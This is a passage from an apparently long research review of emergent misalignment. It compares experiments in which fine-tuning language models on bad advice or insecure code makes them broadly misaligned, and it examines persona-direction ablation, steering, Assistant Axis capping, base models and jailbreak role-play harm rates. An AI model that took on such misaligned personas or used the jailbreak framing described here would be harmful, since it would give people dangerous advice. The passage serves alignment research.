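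For the last row of the table, Nadaf took the assistant direction out of the persona subspace and blocked only what remained. The model could still move away from the assistant along that direction during training, but it did not become misaligned. If distance from the assistant were enough to cause misalignment, some should have appeared, so this result is the strongest causal evidence so far against that explanation.

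Nadaf's experiment does not favour the valence hypothesis over the gate hypothesis, which holds that the model has to leave the assistant persona before it can become misaligned. Both predict that blocking badness will prevent misalignment. The reverse experiment, which Nadaf did not run, would separate them. It would block the assistant direction, after removing badness from it, and leave the persona directions free. Misalignment should still develop if only valence matters, but not if the model has to leave the assistant persona first.

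The result's most serious limit is that the block also removed the narrow behaviour. The unblocked model gave reckless answers to questions on its own training subject 90.2% of the time, and the blocked model never did. A block that left out the assistant direction cut the rate to 0.2%. Nadaf had decided in advance that a drop of more than 5 percentage points would count as a failure. The block may have removed a disposition to misbehave or the ability to play a bad character at all.

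His measure of the narrow behaviour can't distinguish between these explanations, because it uses the same alignment score as the main result. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will make the reckless advice seem to vanish. Nadaf has a separate test of whether a model can still portray a capable bad author on request, but he did not run it on the blocked model. In a related experiment, he restricted changes to the model's weights instead of its activations, and the score on this test fell from 9.31 to 3.50. A random restriction of the same size left it at 9.56. The blocked model may therefore have lost the ability to portray bad characters.

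The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matched only the number of directions removed. The model probably uses four random directions out of 5,120 far less than it uses the persona directions. A fairer control would remove directions that are unrelated to character but make up as large a share of the activations as the persona directions do. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace, and all his results come from one model and one fine-tuning method, low-rank training.

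The effect also depends on when the directions are removed. When Nadaf removed the same directions from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The directions may matter more for learning to misbehave than for misbehaving afterwards, or removal during writing may be a weaker intervention. Blocking the directions in the weight updates had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), so one kind of removal may work even when another doesn't.

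### Adding the persona direction to an ordinary model

Nadaf also ran the induction test. He took the main persona direction at each of the three layers and added it to the original Qwen model, which had no harmful training. The model gave 700 answers at each dose.

| Dose (share of typical activation length) | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent, persona direction |
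|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% |

At a dose of 0.30, the steered model had a misbehavior rate of 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for the fine-tuned model. A researcher who had tried only 0.15 or 0.50 would have found almost no misbehavior, because the push was too weak at 0.15 and the answers were incoherent at 0.50. Under a different counting rule, which weights every answer equally and includes answers close to the training subject, the steered model's rate at 0.30 is 58.3%.

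Nadaf did not repeat the injection with the assistant direction removed. His full list of experimental conditions includes that version only for the removal test. If the main persona direction has the average overlap of 0.565 with the assistant direction, a dose of 0.30 also pushes the model along the assistant direction by about 0.17 of a typical activation's length. Without the missing test, we can't tell whether the harm comes from the badness in the persona direction, its distance component, or both.

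The removal test makes the second explanation unlikely but leaves the other two. Repeating the injection with three directions would test them: the persona direction without its assistant component, the assistant component alone, and both together. If the first produced about as much harm as the original direction, that would support the valence reading. If neither part alone produced much harm but the two together did, that would support the gate explanation. Injection needs no training, so this experiment would take less compute than most of the others.

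### Restoring and suppressing the assistant feature

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (Tom Dupré la Tour, December 2025) examined the 1,000 features that training on bad advice weakens most in GPT-4o, whereas earlier work on the toxic persona had examined the features it strengthens. To test whether each weakened feature could repair the misaligned models, Dupré la Tour added its direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical activation length.

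Many of the ten best repairing features respond to advice, explanations or answers in a question-and-answer format. The strongest, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, was also the one that harmful training had weakened most. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is more active than any other feature. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Incoherence also stayed below 1%, which matters because a steered model can appear safer by writing nonsense. The other repairing features all made answers less coherent.

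Suppressing the assistant feature made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", according to the model that compared them. OpenAI also tried to misalign the original model by suppressing each of the weakened features. Many of the features that were best at realigning the misaligned model had only a limited ability to misalign the original. The misaligned-persona features, by contrast, could be used both to misalign the original model and to realign the misaligned one.

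This asymmetry suggests that the two sets of features play different causal roles. OpenAI describes the misaligned-persona features as actively driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. On this account, strengthening the assistant features can reduce existing misalignment, but weakening them doesn't cause misalignment unless something else is driving it.

The pattern fits the gate reading well. Restoring the assistant persona closes the gate even if a bad character is available. Suppressing the persona opens the gate but doesn't supply a bad character, so the answers become odd instead of malicious. A pure distance reading predicts that suppression would cause harm. Valence alone doesn't easily explain why restoring the assistant helps, unless the assistant feature itself carries some goodness.

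That last possibility is still open because nobody has removed valence from the feature. The words closest to two of the other repairing features include "responsibly" and "ethically", so at least some of these features seem to have moral content.

The two models' different starting points could also create an asymmetry. Suppose every feature shifts a single tendency to do harm, and the misalignment rate is a logistic (S-shaped) function of that tendency. The misaligned model has a rate of 50%, and the original model's tendency is 8 units lower, which gives a rate of 0.03%. A feature that shifts the tendency by 5 units could lower the misaligned model's rate to 0.7% but raise the original model's rate only to 4.7%. The feature would look like a brake even though it shifts the tendency by the same amount in both directions.

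But if there were only one such tendency, the features that best repair misalignment should also be the best at causing it. OpenAI found that many of them weren't, which favours the view that there are two roles. The remaining doubt is about steering strength, since OpenAI tested every feature at a single strength. Testing the assistant feature across a full range of strengths, with harm and whimsy scored separately, would show whether stronger suppression eventually produces malice or only makes the prose stranger.

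### Steering and capping on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues steered three models along the whole Assistant Axis instead of one feature. Their first experiment used 50 roles that models normally play while calling themselves an AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Steering away from the assistant made all three models take on new identities more often. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended toward nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama's and Gemma's responses became mystical and theatrical. The axis influences who the model claims to be, but identity questions give a model little opportunity to do harm.

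In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues measured harm using 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the request without the character. Steering towards the assistant reduced the harm significantly, usually because the model redirected the conversation. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested organising a boycott instead of the sabotage it had suggested without steering. Steering away from the assistant increased the harm only slightly.

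The small increase is weak evidence against the distance reading. The jailbreaks had already moved the models away from the assistant and given them bad characters, and the rate was already 88.5%, so it had little room to rise. A better test would steer the models away from the assistant without giving them a character, then make the same harmful requests. The starting rate would be under 5%, so any substantial effect of distance should be visible.

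Capping is a conditional kind of steering that acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. With h for the activation, v for the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and τ for the lowest projection allowed, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 3, an activation with projection 1 moves up to 3, and one with projection 5 stays at 5. Lu and colleagues set τ near the default assistant's average projection and capped eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They compared many settings and reported the best, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

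The 60% reduction shows that position on the axis influences harm. The remaining harm counts against a pure distance reading, because it occurred while capping kept the model's projection at or above a normal assistant's in the capped layers, though the axis may miss some components of distance. A larger problem is that the axis partly encodes harmlessness, so steering towards the assistant and capping may both reduce harm by making the character morally better rather than more like the assistant. Repeating both interventions with the cleaned distance direction would show how much of the effect remains.

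### Why subtracting a direction can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt also removed a misaligned-persona direction, this time from a Qwen2.5-32B model that they had trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% of all answers, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

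They then removed the direction during low-rank training on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% without the intervention and 4.4% with a random direction removed. The narrow behaviour mostly survived, with 8.0% of the model's code still insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. In Nadaf's experiment, blocking misalignment also abolished the behaviour that the training data taught, but this result shows that it doesn't always do so. However, they ran each training condition only once.

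Steering away from the persona direction during training had the opposite effect. In a 7B model trained on bad medical advice, it raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Steering with random directions of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

Removing a direction sets every activation's projection onto it to zero. Negative steering instead subtracts the same amount from every projection, which can push it below zero. If two activations have projections of 7 and 3, removal changes both to 0, while subtracting 4 gives 3 and −1. Repeating the removal changes nothing, but subtracting 4 again gives −1 and −5.

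The difference matters especially during training. Suppose a projection of 7 helps the model produce the bad advice that training rewards, and the researcher keeps subtracting 4. The model can compensate by learning to produce 11. When the steering stops, the extra 4 remains, and the model is worse than if the researcher had done nothing. Removal prevents this compensation because it erases whatever the model writes along the direction at that layer. Drake and Eberstadt explain their result by this kind of compensation. They call it the mirror image of a method from Chen and colleagues, who added a bad trait's direction during training so that the model was under less pressure to learn the trait.

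Nadaf attributes the reversal to the operation, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The steering experiment used a 7B model during training, while the removal experiment on medical advice used a 32B model after training. Nadaf's one test of removal during training shows that it can work, but that test used different data (harmful advice), a 14B model and low-rank training. Running removal and negative steering on the same 7B model, with the same medical data, would show whether the operation is responsible.

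Until then, a rise in misalignment after negative steering during training shouldn't be read as a sign that the direction protects the model. Neither result shows whether the direction works through valence or distance, because the persona direction that Drake and Eberstadt used mixes the two.

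## Repeating the tests in models without a trained assistant persona

Most of the experiments so far began with a model that had an assistant persona, so harmful training could have worked by moving the model away from that persona. A base model, which has been pre-trained but not trained as an assistant, has no such persona. If training on bad advice also makes a base model misbehave and shifts its activations in a similar way, departure from a trained assistant persona can't be the whole explanation.

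The valence reading predicts that harmful training will do about as much damage to a base model as to its assistant version, because both learned what bad people are like from the same text. A strict distance reading predicts little or no damage, because the base model has no trained default to leave. The gate reading predicts that the base model will stay harmless until something gives it a bad character, and will then behave at least as badly as the assistant version, because nothing holds it back.

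### Changes to the method

A base model continues text and does not treat a message as a request. It may follow a bare question with more questions, as if writing a questionnaire, so the prompt has to make an answer the likely continuation. Drake and Eberstadt do this with the same plain-text template for the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so the prompt format can't explain a difference between them.

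To find out how a base model describes a speaker, Lu and colleagues wrote the opening of a sentence, such as "My job is to", and let the model finish it. The completions varied so much that a judge model summarised each in a few words and then sorted them into eight to ten categories.

Characters also need a different set-up, because a base model has not been trained to follow a system prompt. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) described a person called Alex in the third person and asked what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. The kind cook and the cruel cook fit this format easily. So do the good and harmful assistants, if they are described as two AI programs that write in the same manner, one giving sound advice and the other ruinous advice. The main advantage of this design is that, in a base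 model, the assistant is one described character among many.

Base models' answers are harder to judge because the models wander off the subject, and some hardly write prose. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on their coding datasets, it answered every question with code. They had to place each test question inside the code of a small web application. The model might then list harmless things it would do as ruler of the world but include a command that deletes every file on the computer. Such a command is an example of the insecure code the model had learned to write rather than a new kind of misbehaviour. To exclude these answers, they raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than bad code. Drake and Eberstadt avoided much of this trouble by choosing a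 general-purpose base model that writes prose.

### Harmful fine-tuning in base models

The table gives the misaligned share of all answers in Drake and Eberstadt's base-model cells and the matching assistant cells.

| Training data | Method | Base model | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Full | 21.25% | 22.12% |
| Good medical advice | Full | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| Insecure code | Full | 0.00% | 0.12% |
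| Insecure code | Low-rank | 1.84% | 3.41% |

Training on bad medical advice did about the same damage whether or not the model had assistant training. With 800 answers per condition, the 95% interval for the gap between the two models is about −3 to +5 percentage points. That interval covers only sampling error, not variation between training runs, because each medical result comes from a single run.

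The good-advice control is important because fine-tuning a base model on 7,049 answers to health questions turns it into a kind of adviser. Neither fine-tuned base model had a trained assistant persona to move away from, and both learned to give advice, but only the one that learned to give bad advice misbehaved on other subjects.

The untouched base model gave misaligned answers only 11 times in 2,000 (0.55%). When Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent answers, the rate was still no higher than 1.1%. Lacking a trained assistant persona is therefore not enough to make a model misbehave on these questions.

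The activations also fit the strict distance reading poorly. Low-rank training on insecure code moved the base model slightly towards its own assistant-trained version (cosine +0.24), even as it moved the model towards the misaligned persona. This is weak evidence, because secure code moved the base model in the same direction (+0.12), and the axis between the two versions may partly reflect habits such as answering a question directly.

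Drake and Eberstadt could also detect the persona direction in the base model. A classifier based on it reached an AUC of about 0.89, meaning a randomly chosen misaligned answer scored higher than a randomly chosen aligned one about 89% of the time. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across four training runs and fell to chance when they shuffled the labels. Like the persona axis itself, the classifier may have picked up voice as well as morals. The persona directions from the base and assistant lineages had a raw cosine of about 0.80 but only 0.31 after whitening, so calling them the same direction overstates their similarity.

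Steering gives some causal evidence. The transplant that produced 3.55% misaligned answers applied a direction from the misaligned assistant version to the base model. The reverse transplant worked about as well. Applying a direction from the misaligned base model to a model trained on secure code produced 67 misaligned answers in 2,000 (3.35%), compared with 1 for a random direction.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the base model. It reports in one place that steering mostly damages the base model's coherence, and in another that the base model expresses the misalignment while assistant-trained models resist it. The counts favour the second account, since all 71 misaligned answers from the steered base model were coherent prose. But the effect is small, and the direction from bad medical advice clearly affected the base model only at the highest dose.

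Betley and colleagues also trained five base models on each coding dataset, and those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers far more often than those trained on secure code. The models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often than assistant versions tested in the same web-application format. The gate reading predicts this if assistant training normally restrains a model, but Drake and Eberstadt's results for insecure code suggest the opposite. Betley and colleagues advise caution about their absolute numbers, because a web page with a pop-up inviting users to join a cult counts as both insecure code and misbehaviour.

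An explanation that doesn't involve characters would also fit the medical results. Several of the standard test questions ask for advice, so both versions of Qwen may represent them as similar to medical questions. Li and colleagues found that harm fades as questions become less like the training data. If that holds here, harm would spread equally far in both versions, whether or not either one represents a villain.

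### Models without safety training

Wang and colleagues removed a smaller part of the usual training. They used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had post-trained without safety-related questions or refusals and then rewarded for answering every request. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version did.

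The result was different when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. A helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when the model learns from its own answers than when it copies answers written for it.

These experiments show that emergent misalignment does not depend on undoing safety training. They provide little evidence about distance from the assistant persona, because a helpful-only model is still a trained assistant. The reinforcement learning result is more direct evidence of where the misbehaviour comes from. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written answers, yet training on rewards was enough to produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues infer that training may draw on a representation the model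 already has.

### The "evil" vector during pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for that kind of representation in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout pre-training). At each of 17 checkpoints, the researchers built a persona vector from the model's continuations of text about an evil Alex and text about a harmless Alex.

A usable "evil" vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Earlier checkpoints could not write well enough for the method to work, so the representation may have formed even earlier. The first vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final one, but they still made the finished assistant model more evil when added to its activations.

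This contrast is cleaner than the usual one between an evil AI and a helpful AI. Alex is a person in both descriptions, so the difference between them comes close to that between a cruel outsider and a kind one, in a model that has never had assistant training. The result is good evidence that a representation of bad character forms before assistant training and can still influence the trained assistant. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not train OLMo-3 on harmful data, so we don't know how closely the vector matches the misbehaviour direction. The "evil" and "impolite" vectors also changed in parallel during pre-training, which raises the old worry that a moral direction partly measures manners.

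The strength of the effect depends on the format and the model. In the OLMo base model, the vector from character descriptions raised the evil score by 21.5 points out of 100 in dialogue and by 6.7 in narration. In a second model, Apertus-8B, "evil" vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant version.

In OLMo-3, the vector's effect rose after the first stage of assistant training, in which the model imitates example conversations, and dropped after the next, in which it learns to prefer some answers to others. This suggests that part of assistant training makes bad characters harder to bring out, much as the gate reading requires.

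### An assistant-like character before assistant training

The main objection to all this evidence is that a base model may already contain something like the assistant. Lu and colleagues took role-played answers from the assistant version of Gemma 2 27B, ran them through the base version, and repeated their analysis. The main components of variation between characters were nearly identical in the two versions. However, the assistant version had written all the answers, so some of the similarity may come from the text itself.

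Lu and colleagues' steering experiment doesn't have this weakness. They took the Assistant Axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and collected 400 completions of each sentence opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers with supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, more who called themselves friendly, kind or helpful, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters already represented in the base model, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI.

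A base model therefore has an assistant-like region even though it has no trained default. A plain-text question followed by an answer may be enough to put the model in that region, and bad medical advice may then move it away. The good-advice control can't rule this out, because good advice keeps the model close to the helpful professionals.

Pre-training text may also include examples of the assistant persona. Drake and Eberstadt point out that modern collections include text written by aligned models, so they conclude only that the persona direction exists before post-training. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot conversations could have learned the assistant as a character, along with the evil chatbots from fiction.

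### Where this leaves the three readings

The base-model results count heavily against the claim that harm comes from leaving a *trained* assistant. They are still compatible with a broader distance reading, in which the starting point is the helpful professional that the model learned from ordinary text. To explain the results, this reading must also assume that leaving this character is harmful in itself. The steering results don't support this assumption, since a spiritual vocation is not a vice, but Lu and colleagues did not measure harm in the base models.

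The valence reading explains, without further assumptions, why bad medical advice damaged the base and assistant models equally and why the "evil" vector appears early, but it has not been tested in a base model with kind characters who are far from the helpful professional. The gate reading is consistent with the untouched base model being harmless. However, it also implies that the assistant persona should offer some protection, and the persona offered none against bad medical advice. The 7,049 bad answers may have been enough to overwhelm any protection. Training on smaller amounts of bad advice would test this. If the persona does offer some protection, the base model should become misaligned after less bad advice than the assistant version.

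### A cleaner corpus

Filtering is one way to remove the assistant from the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI, using a filter that flagged 9.30% of the pre-training documents. Fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered models on the same bad advice would show whether discussion of AI in the pre-training text contributes to emergent misalignment. However, the filter works from a list of terms, so it would miss a chatbot's answer about boiling eggs that never mentioned AI.

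These models can also be used to test whether leaving the AI character does more harm when that character is good. Tice and colleagues told each base model that it was an AI and offered it a good and a bad course of action. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad one 45% of the time, while a model also trained on many synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. Neither model has had assistant training, but the AI character is much better in the second, so the test would compare the two.

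Models trained on old text offer a more thorough solution. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its developers used conventional software to transcribe the scanned pages because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cut-off, and lists several other such models. Talkie and TypewriterLM both have public base checkpoints, which suit these tests better than the conversational versions because the latter have had further training.

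Talkie's base checkpoint is the best candidate because it is the largest and was not trained on any chatbot answers. The fine-tuning data would need to be rewritten to use advice that a reader in 1929 would have recognised as dangerous, such as giving a baby laudanum to stop it crying. A modern base model of similar size should be trained on the same data as a positive control. Without this control, a negative result could simply mean that Talkie is too weak, since Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent in less capable models.

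Even Talkie's training data contains many kindly doctors and advice columnists, so the crossed design is still necessary. One fine-tuned version could be a physician who recommends slow poisons in measured professional prose, and another a gentle hermit who gives sound advice phrased as visions. If the misbehaviour direction measures valence, the physician should score high and the hermit low. If it measures distance from the helpful professional, the hermit should score higher than the physician.
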